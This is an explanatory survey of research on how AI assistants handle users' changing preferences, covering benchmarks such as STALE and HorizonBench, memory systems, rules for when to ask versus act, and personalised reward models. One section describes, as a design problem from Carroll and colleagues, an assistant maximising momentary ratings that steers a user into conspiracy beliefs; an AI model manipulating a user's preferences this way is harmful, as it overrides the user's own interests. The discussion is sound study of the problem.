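If a user who cycles to work mentions that she has broken her leg, an assistant should plan her commute differently, even though she hasn't mentioned cycling. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 pairs of remarks like these, placed within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half of the pairs, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the new remark concerns something else that affects the old one, as with the broken leg. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested, gave an acceptable answer to each of three questions.

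| Question | Example | Same subject | Related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Does the user still commute by cycling?" | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old state | "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4's was 15.7%. The first and last rows show that a model can recognise an outdated belief when asked about it but still act on that belief when not asked.

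The low scores in the middle row are harder to interpret. In a real conversation, the user would be the one asking. If she says she rides every day, that is newer and better evidence than the remark about her leg, and an assistant that contradicts her may be wrong. A broken leg also interrupts a habit without necessarily ending it, and the bike will need maintenance either way.

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested, to find out where such systems fail. On direct questions, LightMem retrieved the newer remark 77.5% of the time, but more than half of its answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the newer remark. The old entry was among the three closest matches it looked up in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update and left the rest in memory alongside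 the new ones.

Their own prototype, CUPMEM, makes that decision as each conversation arrives. A language model looks through old entries on the same and related subjects and keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks the present value as unknown. The last option suits the broken leg example, where the user can't cycle for now but the assistant doesn't know how they get to work instead. GPT-4o mini scored 68.0% with CUPMEM and 8.7% without it. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. *PACMI* (2026), a similar proposal, also keeps retired entries on file, as belief records do.

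### How HorizonBench tests changed preferences

STALE mostly concerns circumstances, such as where someone lives. HorizonBench, the source of the chief executive's story, tests whether models can work out a new preference from an event. Real conversations can't provide the answers, because nobody records what a user truly preferred on a given day. Li and colleagues therefore work backwards, deciding first what each simulated user prefers and then generating conversations to match:

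1. A program gives the user a set of linked preferences.
2. Life events follow over six months. Each has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the 13-week survey. When one does, a language model writes the event together with new values for two to five linked preferences.
3. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new values. Later conversations may or may not reveal them.
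4. When a preference has not come up for 30 days, the user makes a request to which it applies.
5. A language model writes five replies to the request, one that suits the current preference and four that suit other values. If the preference has changed, one of the four suits the old value.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, she talks about a breakup and enjoys replies that tell stories. Over the autumn, events such as a fire at the restaurant change several of her preferences, and by late November she wants step-by-step plans. The evening before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". Of the possible replies, the correct one sets out three steps. Another fits her old preference by telling a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, and the rest offer reflective questions, quick tips or sympathy.

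One wrong reply reflects the user's old preference, to separate two kinds of error. If a model fails to track the user's preferences at all, its errors should be spread evenly across the four wrong replies, 25% each. If it recalls the old preference but misses the change, more than 25% of its errors should be the reply that reflects the old preference.

All 25 models in the main test picked it in more than 25% of their errors, with an average of 29.2% (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 31.4%). All 25 were also less accurate when a preference had changed, averaging 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones (a gap of 2.7 points before rounding). Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best overall score at 52.8%, scored 51.3% on changed preferences and 54.8% on unchanged ones. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what users said and knowing what they want now are separate capabilities,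 and that the models they evaluated lack the second.

### Whether the models failed to update

The effects are consistent across models, but small. On 100 questions about changed preferences, the average model makes about 75 errors. If these were spread evenly across the wrong answers, 19 would match the old preference, and about 22 do. The same models get 72 of 100 questions wrong when preferences haven't changed, so most of their errors must have some other cause.

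This is partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They showed each candidate to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered incorrectly, which left 4,245 of 45,006. This removes questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favours questions whose correct answer looks wrong without that knowledge. A model that ignores the history will then do worse than random guessing, and ten of the 25 models scored below 20%. Average accuracy was 11.9 points higher on a set that required only three of the five models to be wrong than on a comparable set that required all five. Because of this filter, 52.8% is a poor guide to how often an assistant would serve a real user well.

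The 29.2% figure also varies widely depending on which of three language models generated the histories. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of errors in histories by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in those by Gemini 3 Flash, which is about what we would expect if errors were spread evenly. The tendency to choose old preferences therefore comes almost entirely from o3's histories, which supply fewer than a quarter of the questions. The gap in accuracy is more consistent, at between 2.5 and 2.9 points for all three.

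The average may also understate the problem. With the looser filter, the old preference accounted for 54.3% of errors. Multiple-choice questions may also hide some reliance on old preferences. On another benchmark of changed preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without answer options, but old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers and 29.4% when it chose from a list. Because the share depends so much on question design, it can't be used to estimate how often assistants fall back on old preferences in daily use.

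The intended answers are also open to doubt, because a language model decided how each event would change the user, and real people might react differently. Chen might like stories after a breakup and plans before a debate without having changed at all. Li and colleagues had three human annotators check each of 60 questions. The annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said about the event, then chose which of the five values would describe the user afterwards. A majority picked the intended value for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70%.

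So people can recognise how most of the changes follow from their events. But the annotators had an easier task than the models because they knew which event and which preference to consider. Every preference in the sample had also changed, so an annotator who suspected this could rule out the old value.

### What newer models do with the relevant conversations

The November 2026 version of HorizonBench includes a more direct test. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any that later expressed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user states the change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

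| Input | Typical length in tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations | 5,300 | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 5,300 | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Removing 95% of the text didn't help either model, so finding the evidence wasn't the difficulty. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which is consistent with the models having failed to draw the conclusion themselves.

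For GPT-6 Astra, the controls support this reading. A paraphrase that never named the new value raised its accuracy by 16.9 points, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing an inbox made no difference. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the inbox sentence added 4.6, so little of its gain can be credited to learning about the change.

The two models also differ on the 42 questions for which all three annotators had agreed on the intended value. Gemini 4 Argon answered 32 correctly when given the full history and 35 when given the relevant conversations and told what had changed, so it could evidently infer most of these changes without help. GPT-6 Astra answered 14 correctly in the first condition and 24 in the second. Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits GPT-6 Astra well, but at least one current model infers a user's new preference fairly reliably when the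 event makes it clear.

GPT-6 Astra gets about half of the 200 questions wrong even after the user has stated the change. Some of these errors may occur because some replies don't express their intended value clearly enough. When the two models had to name the value that a single reply expressed, their answers matched the generator's label about 82% of the time. The other errors presumably resemble those of the assistants that learned a preference by asking and then failed to apply it.

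### Why retrieval and memory notes did not help

Developers often handle long histories by searching them for relevant messages, so Li and colleagues also tested replacing the full history with ten messages, chosen by keyword search, by similarity of meaning or by date. Every model they tried did worse. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%.

A search based on the question tends to miss the event, just as the search for hotels missed the wheelchair. Keyword search found the conversation containing the event for 18.5% of the questions, while the same number of messages drawn at random would have included it for 22.1%.

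GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% on this test when given the facts Mem0 had extracted and stored, and 19.3% when given the full history. Neither score was better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about whether Mem0 would help a stronger model.

Notes written by the newer models are a fairer test. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words about the user. They were told to record any preference that had changed and why. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they answered from these notes, compared with 27.0% and 58.0% when they answered from the conversations themselves. HabitusMem lost accuracy in a similar way when its writer couldn't see the request. A note-taker who doesn't know the request has little reason to record what a restaurant fire implies about pep talks. CUPMEM checks related entries whenever an event comes up, which might catch more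 of these changes if the model doing the checking recognizes the connection.

### When only time has passed

Some records go out of date without any new message. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave five models a conversation in which a user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6, along with notes on how to prepare for it. One or four months after the appointment, the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. A good reply treats the appointment as past but doesn't assume that the user attended.

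When the question left out the date, four of the models nearly always looked it up but often failed to act on it. Among 346 of their replies with visible reasoning, 342 noted that the appointment had passed, but 116 of those still told the user to prepare for it. A longer gap didn't make this error less common. When Su and colleagues added a note that the date had passed, the error fell from 73 of 123 matched cases to none. Ordinary software can compare two dates, so an assistant's designers can supply the result rather than have the model infer it. About half of the corrected replies suggested that the event had taken place, although this count includes hedged phrases.

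In 58 of 87 replies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the date had passed and then ignored that fact. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in none of its 84 replies, so the problem may not last long.

Preferences are harder to date than appointments because they have no day on which they expire. The assistant needs an estimate of how quickly each kind goes out of date. If a user has a chance h of replacing a preference in any given month, and never returns to it, the probability that it still holds after t months of silence is:

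P(still holds) = (1 − h)ᵗ

If a preference had a 3% chance of changing each month, an invented rate, it would have a 69% chance of holding after a year and 48% after two. A priority tied to a current project might have a 20% chance of changing each month, which would leave a 51% chance of it holding after three months. The repeated ratings that Li and colleagues released could be used to estimate real rates for some everyday preferences, though only over 13 weeks. Whether the assistant should act on a preference with a 51% chance of holding, or ask first, depends on how serious a mistake would be.

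Even a recently stated preference can be out of date if an event has since changed it. In a version of HorizonBench where the user had last stated the preference no more than two weeks before the question, answering with the old value still accounted for 47.7% of errors on changed preferences.

### Changes the assistant itself causes

An assistant can also cause a user's priorities to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw some. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total is positive from the third one onwards, so an assistant that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected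 at the start.

A perfect updating rule wouldn't prevent this. It would correctly detect that Bob now wants more conspiracy theories. Bayes' rule estimates what a person wants at a given time, but it doesn't assess whether the person should have come to want it.

An assistant also can't tell from the pattern of ratings alone whether a change is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same ratings can describe a change that seems desirable. A child who hates her first violin lesson and comes to love playing might give exactly the ratings Bob did.

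They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an assistant should serve, and find a problem with each:

| What the assistant aims to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Her final preferences | Ignores any objections she had along the way |
| Her initial preferences | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
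| The preferences she would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Her preferences at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Her immediate preferences, with no regard for the future | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Leaves the moral choice to the designer |
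| Only what every version of her would prefer to having no assistant | Often permits only doing nothing |

The third row can go wrong in another way. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

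Even a stated change can raise this difficulty. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A belief record that always gives priority to the latest statement would mark the first request as superseded, but Alice made that request to cover moments like this one. She may also have reconsidered, in which case refusing would overrule her.

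The chief executive's assistant could face a less obvious version of the same problem. If it has given her only short answers since June and she says in December that long discussions bore her, her new job may have changed her taste, or six months of short answers may have. She would say the same thing in either case. The assistant can record how rarely it offered her anything longer, but to measure its own influence it would need to know what she would have come to prefer without that influence, which nobody can observe. Even if the assistant did cause the change, she might be glad of it.

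## Choosing when to act on a remembered priority and when to ask

An assistant can seldom be sure that a stored preference still holds, but it has to reply anyway. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes five actions the assistant can take. Suppose that in March the chief executive asked for the cheapest flights, and she has since mentioned that a stopover left her exhausted.

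| Move | What the assistant might tell her |
|---|---|
| Act on the preference | "The cheapest flight is $180, with one stop." |
| Ask | "What matters most to you on this trip?" |
| Confirm | "You usually take the cheapest flight. Do you still want that?" |
| Hedge | "You could pay $180 with a stopover or $320 direct." |
| Change course | "The last stopover wore you out, so I looked for direct flights this time." |

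If a user has asked for the cheapest flight before but recently complained about a bad trip, any response the assistant chooses may have a drawback. Searching for the cheapest flight again is a mistake if she no longer wants it, and giving price less weight is a mistake if she was only complaining about that one trip. Asking or confirming takes up her time, and offering several options leaves her to compare them herself.

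### A rule for when to ask

The simplest case is a choice between acting and asking. Suppose that acting correctly gains the user g, acting on an outdated preference loses her l, and a question costs her c but reveals what she wants now. If p is the chance that the stored preference is out of date, then on average:

value of acting = (1 − p) × g − p × l

value of asking = g − c

The first line can be rewritten as g − p × (g + l). Asking is therefore better when c is smaller than p × (g + l), or in other words when

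p > c ÷ (g + l)

How sure an assistant should be before acting without asking depends on the stakes, as an example with invented figures shows. A chief executive asks for a summary of a report, and the assistant's record says that she likes one page. A summary of the right length saves her two minutes, one of the wrong length wastes one minute, and answering a question takes her half a minute. The wrong length therefore leaves her three minutes worse off than the right one, so the assistant should ask if the chance that her preference has changed is above 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17%. If the preference has a 3% chance of changing each month, the assistant can rely on it for about six months after she last stated it.

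Now suppose she wants a non-refundable flight. The right booking saves her 30 minutes of searching and the wrong one wastes four and a half hours, a difference of 300 minutes. Asking still takes half a minute, so the threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 300, or 0.17%. With the same 3% monthly chance of change, the probability that her preference has changed passes that threshold within two days, so the assistant should confirm almost every time.

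The rule also applies when the assistant has a new best guess. If the remark about the stopover makes it 95% sure that she now wants direct flights, it should compare switching to them with asking her, and p is the 5% chance that this guess is wrong.

Answers can also be wrong, so *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how to tell changed preferences from tampered memories, gives each answer a fixed chance of error, e. This raises the threshold to e + c ÷ (g + l). In Boerstler and colleagues' controversial kidney cases, people gave their less usual answer about one time in seven. If the chief executive were as inconsistent about flights, asking her would be worthwhile only when p was above about 14%. Below that level, an answer that contradicts the record is more likely to be a slip than a change of mind.

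The user may not want help at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an open email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It had two thresholds. Below the lower one it did nothing, between the two it asked the user, and above the higher one it opened the calendar and tried to fill in the appointment. Horvitz points out that the thresholds should depend on the situation. For example, the program should be surer before acting when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm then.

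How much a question burdens the user depends on its timing and length. LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer emails, because users took longer to read them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites later experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison between asking and acting, but penalizes messages only beyond a word limit.

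An assistant can resolve some doubts without asking the user. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) separate questions that only the user can answer from facts that an assistant can look up, such as whether a restaurant is still open in the evening.

### Tests of the rule

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) tested a more general version of this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimated how likely each possible intention was, simulated answers to several questions, and asked the best question only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth one point, and diagnosing a disease, worth ten. The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, which ignores how much a mistake matters, kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold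 tuned for the task.

Dong and colleagues fixed the value of each outcome in advance. A real assistant has to estimate g and l, which depend on the priorities it is unsure about. A flight with a stopover does the chief executive little harm if she doesn't mind stopovers. The assistant can at least recognise which actions are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly instructs models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask "as appropriate".

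People seem to follow the rule only loosely. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, about 120 participants imagined a friend asking them to do something, such as fetch a pot from "the cabinet" when the kitchen had one, two or three cabinets. They rated how likely they were to ask which one. Going from one possibility to two raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and a third made no further difference. More serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about four points, much less than they should have under the rule.

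### What people prefer when a preference is in doubt

Dey and colleagues asked people which of the five moves they preferred. For each of 500 dialogues in five languages, three annotators chose between replies that made different moves. The researchers classified the relevant preference in each dialogue as established, uncertain or revised. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, and uncertain if she has only hinted at it or been ambiguous. It is revised if she has signalled that it changed but hasn't yet stated the new one.

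When the preference was established, they chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% when it was uncertain and 6.2% when it was revised. They had no clear favourite among the alternatives. For uncertain preferences, they chose confirming, asking and hedging 27% to 28% of the time each. For revised ones, they chose changing course most often, at 26.2%, barely ahead of confirming, with hedging and asking close behind. This near tie makes sense if the new preference is still unclear, because the assistant may not know what should replace the old one.

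Dey and colleagues used these choices to decide which moves were acceptable for each status, then tested eight models on about 25,000 messages from 250 invented users. In the free-response test, each model wrote a reply, and a panel of language models identified the reply's main move. In the multiple-choice test, each model picked one of four replies, two of which were acceptable.

| Status | Acceptable moves | Free response | Multiple choice |
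|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Act | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | Ask, confirm, hedge | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | Ask, confirm, hedge, change course | 47.9% | 83.5% |

The models mostly went wrong by acting on the old preference, which was the main move in 59% of their replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when it was revised. GPT-5.4 did best, making acceptable moves in 62% of the uncertain cases and 68% of the revised ones, while the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 22% and 24%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and the other commercial models in the test, and may do better.

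The difference between the two tests is smaller than it looks, because random guessing would score 50% on the multiple-choice questions. If we assume that models either recognised an acceptable reply or guessed, they recognised one about 65% of the time for uncertain preferences and 67% for revised ones, still well above their free-response scores. The wrong options were also easier to spot than a real lapse might be, since Dey and colleagues told the model that wrote them to make the mistake obvious from the first sentence.

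Li, Yao and Zheng found a similar inconsistency in a smaller test of 70 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right way to handle a remembered item 81% of the time when it had to name the action, but 53% when it had to call a tool that would carry it out. The instructions for the two versions also differed, so the switch to tool calls may not explain the whole drop.

### Why a correct record barely helped

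The models often missed changes in a user's preferences, so Dey and colleagues tested whether an accurate record would help. They added a summary that listed the user's preferences and correctly marked each as established, uncertain or revised. The summary included an instruction to use this information to decide how confidently to act. The share of acceptable replies changed by −0.6 points for established preferences, +0.4 for uncertain ones and +0.8 for revised ones.

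The models acted on outdated preferences almost as often as before, even though the summary was always right, which no real system could guarantee. The summary contained much the same information as the status field in a belief record, so this is the study's most important result for anyone building an explicit user model.

However, the published template for the summary gives the name and status of each preference but not its current value, so the summary showed the model that a preference had changed but not what it had changed to. Records that give the new value may work better. The agents in Lu and colleagues' small test usually followed such records, and GPT-6 Astra did better on HorizonBench when the user stated the change.

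Other additions to the prompt did little more. Defining the five moves and advising when to use each raised the share of acceptable replies by 3.0 points for uncertain preferences and 3.5 for revised ones. Worked examples raised it slightly more, but they made the models too cautious about established preferences, lowering their score there by 3.4 points. Dey and colleagues also had each model write five replies and kept the best-scoring one. This gained less than a point, so the models must have made much the same move in all five.

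Telling the models which move to make worked far better. They complied about 95% of the time, and acceptable replies rose to 93% for uncertain preferences and 94% for revised ones. The models can make these moves but often don't choose them. A designer could have separate software read the status field, apply the ask-or-act rule and give the model a direct instruction, such as "confirm this before booking". But Dey and colleagues supplied the correct move every time, and real software would sometimes get the status wrong. They don't report a test that combined the status labels with the advice on moves, which would be simpler if it worked.

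A model can still write a poor reply when it is told the right move. Simulated users accepted about 59% of replies when the model had been told the correct move, compared with 44% to 49% for uncertain and revised preferences when it had not.

Models can also ignore a preference they should use. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) asked 16 systems to recall 1,000 preferences and then gave them tasks where those preferences mattered. In their example, an assistant learns of a user's peanut allergy from an email but later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even the best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and they did worst on preferences about health and therapy.

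Here, though, the form of the record made a large difference. With the full history, GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it could recall, compared with 54.6% with Mem0's list of facts. A clear record may therefore help a model more with applying a preference than with holding back when the preference is in doubt.

### Where the choice of move goes wrong

Dey and colleagues looked for an explanation inside four open models by training linear probes, the kind of classifier that Guo and colleagues used to find current preferences in a model's activations. One probe identified the status of the preference 80.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Another identified the move the model was about to make 70.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

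The probes for the two kinds of information relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Removing the pattern for status lowered the share of acceptable replies by 0.3 points and amplifying it raised the share by 1.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Dey and colleagues conclude that the models encode a preference's status but don't reliably use it to choose a move. They acknowledge that status could still affect the choice through some other part of the network.

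The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. Acting on the preference was the main move in more than 60% of replies across the eight models, so a probe that always predicted "act" would have been right more than 60% of the time. Unless Dey and colleagues balanced the examples, the probe's 70.0% accuracy is only a modest improvement. A probe that detects the move poorly would also make the connection to status look weaker than it is.

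They then tried to strengthen the connection through training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded acceptable moves, overall quality and acceptance by a simulated user, raised the four models' average share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. In a second version, a probe read the model's intended move from its activations during the first eight tokens of the reply. The model received an extra reward when the probe's reading matched the mix of moves that people had preferred for that status. The share rose to 65.5% for invented users who had not appeared in training.

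Models can therefore learn to choose better, though these four still scored below GPT-5.4, which averaged 73% without such training. It is less clear whether the gain came from connecting status to the choice of move, because the extra reward also gave that choice more weight in training. Dey and colleagues don't report a comparison that increased this weight without using the probe. Simulated users accepted 48.0% of replies after the second version of training, up from 43.5% after the first.

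### Limits of the scores

Language models wrote the users' messages, planned how their preferences would change and judged the replies, so the test didn't measure how the replies affected real users. The model judges agreed fairly well with human annotators about which replies were acceptable (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The main score also counts only the most prominent move in each reply. An assistant that offers the $180 flight and adds "or would you rather fly direct this time?" may fail, although many people would be happy with that answer. If a reply passes whenever it contains any acceptable move, the averages rise to about 48% for uncertain preferences and 55% for revised ones, so the scoring rule explains only part of the low scores. The rule matters more when an assistant can't easily undo what it does, since a question after a non-refundable booking comes too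 late.

The simulated users didn't always prefer the assistant that made acceptable moves more often. When preferences were uncertain, GPT-5.4 made acceptable moves in 62% of replies and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45%, but the users accepted 52% of GPT-5.4's replies and 66% of Claude's. This may be because some users just want an answer.

### The cost of frequent questions

The annotators judged one reply at a time, so their choices don't show how they would feel about an assistant that checked its assumptions every day. In the benchmark, 77% of the scored messages involve an uncertain or revised preference, so an assistant that always replied acceptably would ask, confirm, hedge or change course in about three-quarters of its replies. Real preferences probably don't change that often, and a model trained on these messages could learn to ask too much.

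A few good questions don't seem to bother people. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 participants received recommendations for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock, and half of them first answered two questions per decision. Those who did were more satisfied, and only 17% of them agreed the questions took extra effort.

However, the questions also made participants more likely to accept recommendations that broke a requirement they had been given, such as a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 81. Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the mistake was in a part they had been asked about and 43% when it was elsewhere. After asking the chief executive about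 stopovers, an assistant should therefore do its own check of the dates and the budget, because she may be less likely to notice a mistake.

*Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that act without being told to, suggests letting users set an asking budget or postpone questions. The assistant would then have to choose which questions to ask. By the rule above, a question is worth p × (g + l) − c. If there is a 40% chance that the chief executive's preferred summary length is out of date, asking about it is worth 0.7 minutes. If there is a 5% chance that her flight preference is out of date, asking about it is worth 14.5 minutes. With one question left, the assistant should ask about the flight, even though that preference is much less likely to be out of date.

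## Judging on a particular person's behalf

An assistant that can't ask the user, or has decided that a question isn't worth her time, has to judge for her. Suppose the chief executive's assistant drafts two replies to an investor, one warm and one brisk. If it shows her only the brisk one, it has predicted that she would choose that one.

Researchers test such predictions by giving a model some information about a person, a request and two options. The model predicts which option the person will choose, and the researchers compare this with the person's real choice. Random guessing scores 50%. But a model can beat 50% without any information about the person, because most people prefer a clear, correct reply to a muddled one. To measure how much the personal information helps, researchers have to compare scores with and without it.

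There are three main ways to use what is known about a person:

| Route | What changes | In the chief executive's case |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The prompt includes a short description of her | "Chief executive, 44, lives in Chicago" |
| Past judgements | The prompt includes choices she has made before | "In June she chose the short memo over the long one" |
| Personal reward model | The model that scores the options adapts to her | Directness raises a reply's score more than it would for most people |

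A language model that uses either of the first two routes is called a personalised judge. Some recent systems combine all three.

### GPT-4 as a personalised judge in 2024

Many researchers were already using language models to check whether replies suited a particular person when Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether such checks were reliable. They gave GPT-4 and three other models personas of real people, made up mostly of demographic facts, and asked about choices those people had actually made. GPT-4 did best on average, at 72.5%, but its accuracy depended heavily on the dataset:

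| Dataset | What GPT-4 had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two responses fits the persona | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which of two AI replies the person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | How the person answered an opinion survey | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | How the person responded to a distressing news story | 59.1% |

The Reddit task inflates the average. As Dong and colleagues point out, one response in that task openly reflects the persona and the other doesn't, so the model only has to match texts. GPT-4 averaged 65.1% on the other three tasks.

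People did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same information. Dong and colleagues showed strangers the personas for 300 of the survey questions, with three strangers predicting each answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, a difference of three questions. This suggests that the personas limited accuracy more than the model did.

GPT-4 also rated its certainty from 1 to 100. On the opinion surveys, it was right 80.4% of the time when its rating was high (around 80 or more) and 60.2% of the time otherwise, but only 16% of its predictions had high ratings. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate when its rating was high.

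A designer could let the assistant act on confident predictions and ask about the rest, but one confident prediction in five would still be wrong. That error rate is above the 17% at which asking became worthwhile in the earlier example of the one-page summary, where the stakes were low.

### Why short personas predict so little

Dong and colleagues blame the low scores on persona sparsity, their term for personas that lack the information needed to answer the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about which drinks they like.

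Suppose a persona fits a thousand people, of whom 600 would choose the first option and 400 the second. A judge given only the persona can be right at most 60% of the time, however capable it is, by predicting the first option for everyone. To reach 80%, it needs information that helps tell the two groups apart.

Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4 when it was given only the person's religion. By their published counts, it was right on 58.8% of the survey questions, compared with 63.4% with the full persona, so the rest of the persona added less than five points. On PRISM, it scored 72.7% in both conditions. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two replies in PRISM is often plainly better, so GPT-4 could have reached that score without modelling the person.

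People's own statements about what they want are more informative than demographics, but not by much. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, gave different kinds of personal information to OpenAI's o3 and asked it to judge a sample of PRISM:

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| A self-description, such as "I value honesty and integrity above all" | 63.2% |
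| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Weights for qualities such as factuality and creativity | 63.6% |
| Instructions for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Weights, instructions and a persona that o3 inferred | 66.2% |

The weights are the closest thing in these tests to a record of priorities. One person gave factuality 98 out of 100 and creativity 9. Giving o3 this kind of information raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points, perhaps because stated weights predict choices poorly. People's own importance rankings did too in Handa and colleagues' study of news articles.

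### How a personal reward model changes the score

An ordinary reward model gives each reply, x, the same score, r(x), for every user. The simplest way to adapt it to a user, u, is to stretch and shift that score:

rᵤ(x) = αᵤ × r(x) + βᵤ

The offset βᵤ allows for users who rate everything high or low, and the slope αᵤ for users who spread their ratings widely or bunch them together. Suppose the shared score is 7 for a Socratic dialogue and 6 for a short framework. If the chief executive is a harsh rater with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −1, her personal scores are 2.5 and 2.0. The dialogue still scores higher, as it would with any offset and any positive slope, because the offset cancels out in the comparison and a positive slope can't reverse the order.

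To predict that she would choose the framework, the model needs a term that depends on both the user and the reply:

rᵤ(x) = r(x) + wᵤ·φ(x)

φ(x) lists the reply's features, and wᵤ lists how much more or less this user cares about each feature than most people do. If the dialogue scores 1 out of 10 for directness, the framework scores 9, and her extra weight on directness is 0.3, the dialogue's total rises from 7 to 7.3 and the framework's from 6 to 8.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she prefers the framework rises from 27% to 80%. In practice, developers often train a neural network that takes both the reply and a representation of the user as input, so the personal term has no separate formula to inspect.

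*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested the first kind of adjustment on PRISM, in which participants from 75 countries rated AI replies from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a shared reward model on the choices of 1,113 participants. It correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 people who weren't in the training data, without any information about them.

Raj then estimated a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 participants. A few ratings give an unreliable estimate, so the method pulls each person's figures towards the population average:

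personal slope = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average slope, where ω = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

The variance τ² measures how much people truly differ, and V measures how noisy the estimate for this person is. If the two are equal, ω is 0.5 and the slope moves halfway to the average. With more ratings, V shrinks and the person's own data counts for more. The method treats the offset the same way.

The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Without the pull towards the average, the error was 23.7. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, which means much of it came from learning how generous each person's ratings are. As the algebra requires, accuracy in predicting which reply a person preferred stayed at 68.3%. That figure is for a group that included people from the training set.

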